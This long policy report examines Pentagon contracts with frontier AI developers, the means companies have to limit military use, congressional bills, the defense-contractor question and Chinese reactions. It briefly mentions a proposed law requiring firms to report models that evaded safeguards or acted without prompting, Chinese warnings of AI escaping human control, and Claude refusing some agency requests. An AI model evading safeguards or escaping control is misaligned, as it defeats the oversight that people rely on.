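OpenAI also says publicly that it has "full discretion" over these filters, including the right to update them. The Pentagon still signed with OpenAI, which is odd given the Pentagon's own complaints about Anthropic. Michael called Anthropic a danger partly because it might change Claude during an operation, even though Anthropic had no means of doing so.

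Perhaps the Pentagon trusts OpenAI more, or unpublished terms limit the updates. President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 also told agencies to require government approval for material changes to AI systems the military depends on. A new filter that blocked something commanders used every day would probably count as a material change. If so, OpenAI has full discretion over updates only as long as the Pentagon doesn't object to them.

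OpenAI keeps its models in data centers and does not install them on "edge" devices, meaning computers at the point of use, such as the one inside a drone. It argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on board.

Keeping the model in the cloud makes some autonomous weapons impractical, because a drone that loses its connection can't use a model in a distant data center. Large language models are also poorly suited to steering a drone. But while the connection holds, a model in a data center could choose a target and send the coordinates to simpler software that guides the weapon. The contract and filters would have to prevent uses like this.

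The Pentagon doesn't need OpenAI for fully autonomous weapons. The Intercept cites an August New York Times report on drones of this kind that run machine-learning software on Nvidia chips.

Companies differ widely in how much control they have over the servers. Meta has almost none once a contractor has downloaded Llama. Anthropic had very little over Claude, which ran on Amazon's servers behind Palantir's software. OpenAI's arrangement would give it much more control if it works as the company describes. Nobody has reported OpenAI using that control to block a military task.

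### Engineers and the redacted oversight section

OpenAI presents its engineers as another safeguard. In its post, it promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop", and it mentions them again when explaining why its models won't run autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

The February 27 amendment describes the engineers differently. Their job is to help government employees install and use the system, and the Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings". These include the combatant commands, such as Central Command, which ran the war in Iran. OpenAI did not mention this in its post.

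Engineers at a combatant command could learn much more about how officers use the model than anyone at OpenAI's headquarters could. They might notice that a planning team was letting the model make decisions it shouldn't. But their job in the visible text is to make the system work, with no mention of supervising anybody. An engineer who objected would be challenging the customer, possibly during a war. Secrecy rules could also prevent the engineer from telling most of OpenAI's staff, or even its chief executive, what had happened.

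The amendment's "System Oversight" section could give the safety researchers a stronger role, but the Pentagon blacked out everything in it except the title. The title could refer to OpenAI watching for misuse, the Pentagon supervising OpenAI's system, or both.

None of the xAI or Google papers released so far has an oversight section. This is only weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because anything comparable to OpenAI's section would most likely be in the documents on their classified deployments, which The Intercept was still waiting for in September.

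### Knowing how the military uses the model

A company can't enforce a limit if it doesn't find out about violations. Anthropic could not directly see what the military did with Claude, and Amodei could not say whether Claude had played any part in the Minab school strike. Google employees warned in April that Google would be equally unable to see how the military used its AI.

Asking questions can also be risky for a company. The government used an Anthropic executive's question about an overseas operation as evidence against the company, and other suppliers will have noticed this.

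Of the companies, OpenAI has the strongest claim to know how the military uses its models, because it has filters and cleared staff. It has not published how many people review flagged requests, whether they can see whole conversations, or whom they may tell. Those details would show more about OpenAI's control than the wording of its three limits does.

### The power to leave

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, though it doesn't expect that to happen. It would first have to discover the violation and convince others that the terms had been broken, which may be difficult because many of the limits depend on how government lawyers read the law. It's also unclear where the two sides would take a dispute, since Other Transaction agreements are exempt from the main statute on contract disputes.

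No frontier developer is known to have withdrawn from military work because the Pentagon broke an agreement. The closest example of a smooth withdrawal is Google's 2018 decision not to renew its Project Maven contract. The Pentagon didn't punish Google, but other companies took over the work.

After Anthropic refused new terms, Hegseth ordered it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and the military continued using Claude for slightly longer than that. A developer can refuse the next contract or withhold the next model, but it may have little control over a copy the military already has.

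A company's threat to leave also becomes less effective as the number of suppliers grows. With eight companies on its classified networks, the Pentagon can lose one without losing access to frontier AI. The companies would have more power if they all insisted on the same limits, but they are competing with each other for work.

### Congress

Congress could set limits that apply to every supplier and that contract negotiators could not bargain away, but it has mostly been trying to find out what the Pentagon agreed to.

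Warren wrote to Hegseth on March 23 and again on July 6. In the second letter she complained that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had given "no details" of the contracts beyond saying that they allow lawful operational use. She asked for the full terms agreed with all eight companies, including changes that either side had proposed during the talks. She also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to select targets, how it checks the results, and whether it runs AI on purchased data about Americans. Another question was whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance", which OpenAI's ban on "deliberate" tracking does not cover.

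Warren asked for answers by July 20, unclassified as far as possible. The Pentagon does not seem to have replied publicly to either letter, though it may have answered privately. A single senator from the minority party can't force it to reply.

Other Democrats have asked about mistakes. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a September letter suggesting that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October the senior Democrats on two House committees questioned President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations. They asked for a closed-door briefing on vendor contracts, cybersecurity safeguards and policies for keeping AI-related documents. Those document policies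 matter because nobody can investigate a model's part in a military decision if officials have deleted the prompts.

The most important bill is the annual defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the AI provisions. Most of them came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The draft would:

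- write the existing reviews of autonomous weapons into law, along with the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment"
- require that operators can supervise a system, intervene and shut it down
- make the military keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses
- ban the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

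Apart from the nuclear ban, the draft regulates autonomous weapons without prohibiting them. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals, and it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. It would not make either of Anthropic's two limits law.

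The draft would still strengthen the companies' contracts. If a contract permits "any lawful use", each new legal requirement automatically narrows what the Pentagon may do under it. Officials also could no longer remove the weapons reviews by rewriting a directive. But much would depend on enforcement, and the draft gives important testing duties to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

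It is uncertain whether these provisions will become law. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compared the version passed by the full House with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the final act.

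A separate bill from Gillibrand and Republican Senator Jim Banks covers the conduct of companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. These companies would have to disclose who can access their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protect those weights, and report cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have 72 hours to report a national-security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious flaw.

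Whether the bill covers the 2025 agreements could depend on how it measures a deal's value. They would qualify by their $200 million ceilings, but the Pentagon had initially committed only about $2 million under each. Either way, the companies would give the Pentagon information that helps it judge whether a model is safe to use. The bill would not help them find out how the Pentagon is using their models.

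### What happened when companies used their controls

The table covers publicly known cases, so it may miss disputes that the companies and the Pentagon settled in private.

| Means of control | Who has it | What happened when it was tried |
|---|---|---|
| Contract limits | OpenAI; reportedly Google; Anthropic until 2026; none known for xAI | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic after it insisted on two limits. OpenAI obtained stronger surveillance wording after a public backlash. |
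| Trained refusals | Probably every developer to some degree, though Claude Gov refuses less | Claude refused some requests from a health agency, and the government used this against Anthropic in court. |
| Filters | OpenAI, by its own account; unclear for the others | No known case of a filter blocking a military task. |
| Control of the servers | OpenAI, by its own account; very little for Anthropic; almost none for Meta | No known test at OpenAI. Researchers linked to the Chinese military used Llama without Meta's permission. |
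| Engineers on site | OpenAI; unclear for Google and xAI | No known case of an engineer stopping or reporting a forbidden use. |
| Knowledge of actual use | OpenAI claims to have it; Anthropic had no direct view | Amodei did not know whether Claude was involved in the Minab strike. The government held an executive's question about another operation against Anthropic. |
| Withdrawal | Any company can decline a new contract; OpenAI says it can also leave if the Pentagon breaks the terms | Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract, and others took over the work. The military used Claude for about six months after designating Anthropic a risk. |

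## Are AI developers becoming defense contractors?

The developers are nowhere near being defense contractors by revenue. Even if the Pentagon spent everything its 2025 prototype agreements allow, it would supply well under 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic now take in, whereas it supplies 63% of Lockheed Martin's sales. But some developers have acquired other features of a contractor, such as military versions of their products and executives with Army commissions. The Pentagon has also shown that it can hurt a company even when it provides little of that company's revenue.

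### Five signs of a defense contractor

A company can sell to the Pentagon without being a defense contractor in any interesting sense, as makers of office furniture do. The label fits better if the company has organized itself around the military. There are five signs of this:

- The Pentagon provides most of its revenue.
- It builds products to the Pentagon's order that few other customers could use.
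- People move between the company and the military, or work for both.
- It spends money to influence the politicians who control the defense budget.
- It follows the special security and accounting rules for defense work.

Lockheed Martin is a useful comparison. According to its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2025, the F-35 fighter jet alone brought in 27% of its sales. The US government plans to buy 2,456 of these jets, and the other buyers are allied governments. For some contracts, the company must certify its costs to the government. It must also follow special accounting rules and let officials review its accounting and purchasing systems. Many of its 123,000 employees need security clearances.

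The table scores the developers against that standard. The scores are rough judgments from public evidence, and classified contracts could change them.

| Developer | Revenue | Products built to order | Shared staff | Political spending | Defense rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Anthropic | Low | Medium until 2026 | Low | Unclear | Medium until 2026 |
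| Google | Low | Low | Low | Unclear | Medium |
| Meta | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| xAI | Low, but its owner SpaceX is a large contractor | Low | Unclear | Unclear | Medium |

Most of the military models are versions of products that the developers also sell commercially. Claude Gov is more specialized than most because Anthropic adapted it for classified work, but commercial customers still paid for most of the underlying technology. OpenAI and Meta come closest to building military products to order in their work with Anduril, OpenAI on drone defenses and Meta on soldiers' headsets.

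OpenAI's technology may also help direct drones. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's orders into instructions for a drone swarm. One successful entry, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to translate spoken commands for the drones. These details come from *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, which favors tighter regulation of military AI.

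The developers follow only some of the rules for defense contractors. To work on classified networks, they need cleared staff and approved systems, as Lockheed Martin does. But their prototype deals are Other Transaction agreements, which are exempt from most purchasing rules. Federal law also exempts companies that don't usually work for the military from certifying their costs. Toh and Ayoub explain that certification matters most when the Pentagon has only one possible supplier, because officials then have few other ways to tell whether a price is fair.

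xAI is an odd case because a defense contractor owns it. SpaceX is the youngest company among the 40 largest government contractors by defense revenue, thanks to its satellite contracts. Anthropic, by contrast, registered for its stock offering under the industry code for packaged software, in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026).

### The Pentagon's share of revenue

Each 2025 agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic said its deal would last two years, which averages out to at most $100 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, it would take in $67.2 billion a year, and the deal would account for at most about 0.15% of that.

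OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, The Next Web reported in November. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when its Pentagon agreement began, according to Fortune. The table repeats the calculation for each company. For the developers, it counts only the prototype agreement, at its maximum value.

| Company and period | Revenue | Yearly rate | Share from the Pentagon |
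|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $67.2 billion | 0.15% at most |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $40 billion | 0.25% at most |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion | 1.8% at most |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2025 | About $3.4 billion | About $14 billion | About 0.7% at most |
| Lockheed Martin, 2025 | $75.0 billion | $75.0 billion | 63% |

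Lockheed Martin (2026) reported annual sales of $75.0 billion in January. The Pentagon accounted for 63% of that, about $47 billion, or $129 million a day. Lockheed Martin receives more from the Pentagon in a day than Anthropic could have received in an average year under its agreement.

The agreements looked more valuable when the companies signed them. In mid-2025, Anthropic's agreement could have added nearly 2% to its revenue if the Pentagon had spent up to the full ceiling. But the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million, less than 0.04% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the mid-2025 rate. It has since ended all its contracts with Anthropic, so the company would be missing at most 0.15% of its current annual revenue, or about 13 hours' worth.

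To depend on the Pentagon as heavily as Lockheed Martin does, Anthropic would need about $114 billion a year from it on top of its present revenue. That is more than a tenth of the defense budget, so the developers are very unlikely to become defense contractors by this measure unless their commercial business collapses.

Palantir and Anduril are much closer to conventional defense contractors. They won Pentagon contracts worth $903 million and $912 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Toh and Ayoub. In a typical year over the past decade, Palantir's defense revenue grew by 54% and Anduril's by 143%. These numbers come from procurement records, which can differ a lot from a company's own accounts. For example, the records show $76 billion for Lockheed Martin, more than its total sales.

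### Damage beyond the contract

The sum leaves out whatever the developers earn when the military uses their models through Amazon or Palantir. Google also has its own cloud business, which in 2022 won a share of a Pentagon contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The Pentagon had awarded about $1 billion of that by early 2026, so Google's cloud sales to the Pentagon may well exceed anything it earns from its prototype agreement.

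The Pentagon can also influence a developer's other customers, because a supply-chain-risk designation restricts what contractors may use. In *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, Mowshowitz wrote that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's original ban on all business with Anthropic would have been "corporate murder" if the government had carried it out as written, but he expected the narrower official notice to cause much less disruption.

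Losing even a small share of its customers' business could cost Anthropic more than losing the contract. If customers who provide 1% of its revenue left to avoid trouble with the Pentagon, the company would lose about $670 million a year at its current rate, more than six times what the prototype agreement could have brought in. A company that sells almost entirely to the Pentagon can also lose its contracts, but it has few other customers who might leave under such pressure.

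Anthropic has warned investors about the danger in its prospectus, which describes possible "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Customers might delay purchases, not buy at all or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company also warned of business disruptions. A prospectus has to list almost everything that could go wrong, so the warnings are not forecasts. Anthropic's revenue had also grown twelvefold in a year, and most of that growth came after the dispute began or while it was building up.

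Other companies may become more careful too. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the September appeals-court ruling "should alarm any government contractor". He also warned that investors will worry if the government seems to punish companies arbitrarily (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). Schruers speaks for an industry that supported Anthropic in court, but the concern is reasonable. A company considering its first Pentagon contract now has to think about what would happen in a dispute with the Pentagon.

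### Executives in uniform, investors in office

In mid-2025, the Army swore four technology executives into its innovation corps as lieutenant colonels in the Reserve. Andrew Bosworth came from Meta and Shyam Sankar from Palantir. Kevin Weil was at OpenAI and has since moved to Meta. Bob McGrew had left OpenAI and was at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

The four help guide the Army's AI strategy and advise soldiers on using the technology in combat. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with private companies. Toh and Ayoub point out that their advice could still lead the Army to use more of their companies' technology. This probably wouldn't require bad faith, because an executive asked how AI could solve a military problem is likely to think first of the AI he helped build.

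More of the traffic into senior posts has come from defense-technology companies and their investors:

- Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, was a senior director at Anduril. He oversees the Army's business operations and its buying strategy.
- Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, cofounded and ran a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors.
- Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, the company that adapted Meta's Llama for military planning.
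- Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in defense technology, sits on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. So does Theo Wold of Palantir.

Obadal promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and to stay out of most matters that affect the company's finances. That should remove the most direct conflict of interest, but he will still have the views and friendships he formed there, which are also part of why governments hire people from industry.

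None of these officials came straight from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes a family link between the president and a newer developer, Reflection AI, one of the companies that agreed this spring to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The president's son, Donald Trump Jr., is a partner at 1789 Capital, which invested in Reflection AI, and he led the investment. The Bulletin treats this as a warning sign of self-dealing but offers no evidence that he influenced the Pentagon's choice.

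### What nine companies received and spent

The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for work with the nine AI firms whose lobbying the Bulletin tracked. The firms spent $7.7 million on defense lobbying, nearly twelve times the roughly $650,000 they spent a decade earlier.

The nine companies are not all AI labs, because the Bulletin also counted companies that own a large stake in a lab with a Pentagon award. Some of the largest investors in AI labs sell the Pentagon cloud computing and other services. The four prototype agreements of 2025 account for about $8 million in initial commitments, or roughly 0.14% of the $5.8 billion. The total is therefore a poor measure of what the labs earn from the military, though it shows how much business their backers and partners do with the Pentagon.

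The $5.8 billion is also small by the Pentagon's standards: about 0.6% of a budget of nearly $1 trillion, and about an eighth of what Lockheed Martin alone receives.

In lobbying, too, the older contractors still spend more, but the newer ones are catching up quickly. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million in 2025 and RTX spent $10.6 million, both slightly less than in 2020. Over the same period, Palantir's spending roughly doubled to $4.4 million and Anduril's roughly tripled to $1.7 million. These figures cover lobbying on every subject, while the Bulletin counted only defense lobbying by its nine companies, so the two sets can't be compared exactly.

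Frontier developers and their executives are also spending on elections, though mainly to influence AI regulation. In August 2025, a group of investors and companies created Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections). It opposes candidates it thinks would slow the use of AI. Its backers include Andreessen and OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman. Meta has announced plans for its own super PAC.

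This spending differs from the traditional way weapons contractors win political support, which is to spread factories across many congressional districts so that the districts' representatives will defend a program's budget. Anduril, which is based in California, may be copying that method. It has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans others in Ohio and Rhode Island, according to Toh and Ayoub. A software company has less to offer a district, although data centers might eventually serve the same purpose.

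### A new military-industrial complex

In 1961 President Dwight Eisenhower warned of a "military-industrial complex", in which the armed forces and weapons makers gain too much influence over the country through their shared interests. Some critics think Silicon Valley is now building another one. Roberto González, a professor at San José State University who studies defense technology, compares the present boom to the California Gold Rush. He told the Bulletin that, unlike in the Gold Rush, taxpayers supply the money. He expects many of the startups to fail, but says funding can keep growing as long as the public can be persuaded to support a larger Pentagon budget.

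The growth in lobbying, the movement of staff and the rise in venture investment support this view. The military also expects to spend enough on AI to attract companies. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, and Toh and Ayoub estimate that AI-related programs for autonomy, surveillance and intelligence could eventually cost more than $75 billion.

A company belongs to what Eisenhower called the military-industrial complex only if it has a strong interest in military spending. If Congress cut the Pentagon's budget in half, Lockheed Martin would be in crisis and Palantir would suffer badly, but OpenAI's finances might barely change. The term therefore fits Palantir, Anduril and their investors much better than it fits the frontier developers.

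### Companies with power over the state

Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London who studies military AI, is more concerned with how technology companies have changed the Pentagon. In the Bulletin, she argues that the military has adopted the industry's habits, including its taste for speed and risk, and that this mainly benefits venture capitalists.

Toh and Ayoub describe how companies gained a role in making policy. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired a national commission on AI that Congress created in 2018. Congress turned more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law in 2021. Critics objected that Schmidt was investing in AI startups while he chaired the commission. More recently, industry leaders have helped shape the rules for buying and testing products that they sell. The Pentagon has meanwhile cut back its own testing of major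 weapons systems, and because many AI systems are proprietary, it may lack the data it needs to check them. Officials therefore rely more on what the sellers tell them.

Still, companies were often asking for changes that officials already wanted. Palantir had been calling for faster buying for years, as had a succession of defense secretaries. On September 10, 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained that the Pentagon's rules were so burdensome that many businesses had stopped trying to sell to it. In 2025, Hegseth said he meant to accept more risk in buying weapons in order to reduce risk in combat.

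Influence over buying rules also doesn't give a company much influence over military operations. When Anthropic tried to keep two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, it lost its contracts, and the Pentagon replaced it with competitors. Toh and Ayoub's concern about concentration may prove more important in the long run. The startups Saildrone and Shield AI rely on Palantir for key parts of their technology, and Anthropic reached the military through Palantir and Amazon. If the Pentagon comes to depend on a few such companies for everything, they will be much harder to replace than Anthropic was.

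### A state with power over companies it does not own

The Anthropic dispute made other writers worry about the government's power. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, saw the dispute as a test of whether a company or the administration decides how customers may use the company's products.

Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the clearest example, Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, against Anthropic. It is uncertain whether the act would have let him take Anthropic's software on his own terms. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities help both sides. Making Anthropic serve the Pentagon ahead of other customers would be a familiar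 use of the act, while making it retrain Claude without its restrictions would be closer to ordering a new product.

The government can also apply pressure through export controls, which it imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026. David Linthicum, a technology analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), expected the two sides to resolve their dispute within 48 hours and then have the same fight six weeks later. He said this kind of regulation discourages research, since OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model if a similar order could cost it billions of dollars. Nolan's account of Anthropic's prospectus lists possible nationalization among the company's political risks.

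jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, regards the dispute as the "opening volley" of a longer contest over how much the government can control these companies. The essay also considers tacit knowledge, the skill that people have but can't easily write down. This may be the companies' best protection. The government could seize a model, but it would have trouble making the researchers stay and build the next one.

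The government used an unusual kind of power against Anthropic. It also has enormous power over Lockheed Martin, but much of that is in the company's contracts. The government can cancel a contract whenever it likes, and if work starts before the two sides agree on a price, it can impose the final terms itself. But when it cancels for its own convenience, Lockheed Martin can normally recover its costs and a profit on the work it has done. Anthropic, by contrast, faced a government-wide ban and a designation that could drive away its customers, and had to go to court for protection.

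The industry's success in escaping the old purchasing rules may have made this worse, because those rules protect contractors as well as the Pentagon. In a dispute, a developer with an Other Transaction agreement might wish it had the protection of the usual law on contract disputes.

Growing state power best describes what has happened to the frontier developers so far. The state's power has limits, since Judge Rita Lin blocked most of the measures against Anthropic and the company kept growing. The explanation that stresses company power has more support in Palantir's case, because the military has built its operations around Palantir's software and would struggle to remove it.

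### The cryptography disclosure

Anthropic kept working with the US government while suing it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had found them separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. Both companies "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

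On December 2, the National Security Agency urged a faster move to newer cryptography. The companies later confirmed that the agency had been referring to their discoveries. At the time, Anthropic was still asking the full appeals court to overturn its exclusion from Pentagon supply chains.

The disclosure is good evidence that cooperation on security can survive a contract dispute, but not that the dispute is easing. Anthropic had always been willing to help with national defense and had objected to only two uses of Claude, neither of which involves fixing weak cryptography. Both companies also had a selfish reason to want the problem fixed quickly, because their own systems need the new cryptography. They have brought their switch to it forward by several years and plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

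The government apparently learned of a serious weakness from the companies, and they needed the government to warn the operators of sensitive networks with an authority that no company has. Without needing a contract or government ownership, officials gained a say in what two private companies told the public about their own research. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check how promptly the companies reported them.

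## How do China and other governments read the turn?

Chinese officials have condemned the US military's use of commercial AI. They don't seem to have cited it publicly as a reason for their own military AI program, which began before the partnerships. US allies have a more practical worry because they are customers of the same companies. In 2026 they watched the US government punish one supplier and then order it to suspend two models that people abroad relied on.

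Some Chinese sources are more authoritative than others. A ministry spokesperson states government policy, and a party journal publishes the approved line. University researchers have more room to explore ideas publicly, within limits. Western accounts of Chinese opinion can include jokes and angry posts that no official would repeat, but they depend on what the writer chose to translate.

### What Chinese officials have said

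The most direct official statements came in March 2026, just after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. On March 3 a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, about talks between the Pentagon and leading AI companies, reportedly over tools that would search China's power grids and other networks for flaws to exploit in a conflict. Mao replied that Washington even asks technology companies to "directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets" (China's foreign ministry, *Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

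Eight days later Jiang Bin, a defense ministry spokesperson, took a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI and about the operations in Venezuela and Iran. In the ministry's *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, Jiang objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and warned that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could come true. He named no company and did not praise Anthropic, which had just refused the demand he was criticizing.

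Much of this was existing policy applied to a new target. In November 2023, about six weeks before OpenAI deleted its ban on military use, another ministry spokesperson, Wu Qian, urged major powers to be prudent with military AI. Wu also opposed using a lead in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty and said weapons should always stay under human control (China's defense ministry, *Jointly Regulating the Development of Military AI*, 2023). Jiang's English text repeats the demand for human control of all relevant weapons, but the Chinese text published with it says more loosely that people should remain in charge. The difference may come from a translator's habit, but it is a reason not to read too much into the English version.

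China doesn't oppose military AI as such. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a United Nations meeting that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University (2026).

None of these officials mentioned OpenAI's 2024 edit, the 2025 awards or the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies. The Chinese government may have commented on them elsewhere.

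In July, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemony" for threatening to sanction Chinese developers (Xinhua, *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In October it protested when Washington ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Xinhua's reports of the two statements don't include the obvious reply that America's own AI companies work on classified military networks.

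The ministry may not have wanted to invite questions about Chinese companies and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It also had a diplomatic reason for restraint, because Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI. The October statement urged Washington to make good use of that dialogue.

### Party and state media

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a long essay titled *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). Its warnings about frontier AI escaping human control attracted attention abroad, but it contains little about the companies' turn to military work. Its passage on military AI makes only general points, that armed forces are deploying autonomous platforms faster, that command systems leave less time for decisions, and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate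 a conflict.

Qing blames "certain countries" for damaging trust and thereby blocking cooperation on military AI. Qing objects to export controls and exclusive groups of countries, but the essay does not name Anthropic or the Pentagon.

State media were more direct about the Anthropic dispute. *AI Crossroads* (Wang, 2026), published in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, reported that many people saw the case as "technological ethics being overridden by political power". This let the magazine use an American company's complaint to criticize Washington.

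Commercial press coverage was sometimes quite neutral. Ifeng's *Pentagon Reportedly Asked OpenAI for a Special AI* (2026) retold The Intercept's story about "minimal refusal rates", described the 2025 prototype agreements and included the denials from OpenAI and the Pentagon. It didn't present the contracts as a threat to China.

### What scholars make of it

The fullest Chinese response to the May agreements is *Drawing the Line* (2026), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai. It argues that using several suppliers at once weakens each company's ability to enforce its own rules. Its main example is Google's classified agreement. Citing Reuters and The Information, the paper reports that Google can't veto the government's lawful operational decisions, whatever the agreement says about surveillance and autonomous weapons. It concludes that a company's published principles may have little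 effect inside a classified network.

The Fudan researchers accept that the Pentagon has good reasons to object to limits set by a supplier. They also decline to blame AI for the school strike in Minab, because the public evidence doesn't support that conclusion. They propose rules that neither the companies nor the military control, with logging and review after the fact. The same questions apply to the PLA, but outsiders know much less about it.

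Jiang Tianjiao, another Fudan researcher, made an argument close to Anthropic's engineering argument, telling *China Daily* that language models are not predictable or stable enough for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Jiang also said that the American push could set off a global arms race (Yang, *Jiang Tianjiao on Anthropic and the Risks of Military AI*, 2026).

In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, Zhou Li (2026) saw a deep contradiction within the US government over who controls AI. The US military had reportedly used generative AI to select targets in Iran, while the Pentagon had labeled a leading developer a supply-chain risk.

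### Chinese opinion through Western eyes

*China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, a survey of Chinese commentary by the American newsletter ChinaTalk, found more irony than alarm. Anthropic's critics enjoyed seeing the company receive a label associated with Chinese companies such as Huawei after it had pressed Washington to restrict China's access to computing power.

The business outlet TMTPost wrote that idealists who try to balance commerce and ethics will end up under "the wheels of power". According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers think their country settled long ago whether a commercial AI company could set limits for the military, since nobody there expected one to. Others were disappointed because they had seen the United States as a place where a company could refuse the state on principle.

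These are selected articles and posts, so they can't establish what most Chinese people think, let alone what the leadership thinks. They suggest that the dispute damaged Washington's long-standing warning that China would use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, because Washington was now punishing a company for refusing to support those same uses.

### The security dilemma

A country that arms only to protect itself can still frighten its rival, because the rival can't be sure what the weapons are for. The rival arms in response, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. It is worst when the same tool serves both defense and attack, as AI often does. A model that helps engineers find and fix weaknesses in American power grids can also find weaknesses in Chinese ones.

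The exchange over power grids in March is a good example of how each side sees the other:

1. The Pentagon discusses AI tools that would look for flaws in China's networks. A person familiar with its thinking calls this "a response to what's coming out of China".
2. Beijing sees preparations to attack its infrastructure. Mao promises to protect Chinese networks "with all measures necessary".
3. The PLA uses commercial AI models in cyber training that includes "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", according to a report by two US House committees in November.
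4. The committees' Republican chairmen cite the PLA's use of AI as a reason to restrict Chinese models further.

The last two steps come from ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The sequence fits the theory, but there is no evidence that the American plan caused the Chinese training. The PLA would probably have wanted AI for cyber operations anyway.

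Larger American programs could have the same effect. The Fudan researchers noted that the administration had asked Congress to raise the budget of a Pentagon group for autonomous systems from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Even if Chinese planners believed every American assurance about human judgment, they would still have to prepare for what that money might buy.

In a Tsinghua University report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University doubts that "security dilemma" is a strong enough term. Qi argues that China and the US both hope new technology will change the balance in their favor, rather than merely preserve their present positions. They could therefore, in Qi's words, "win the race but lose security".

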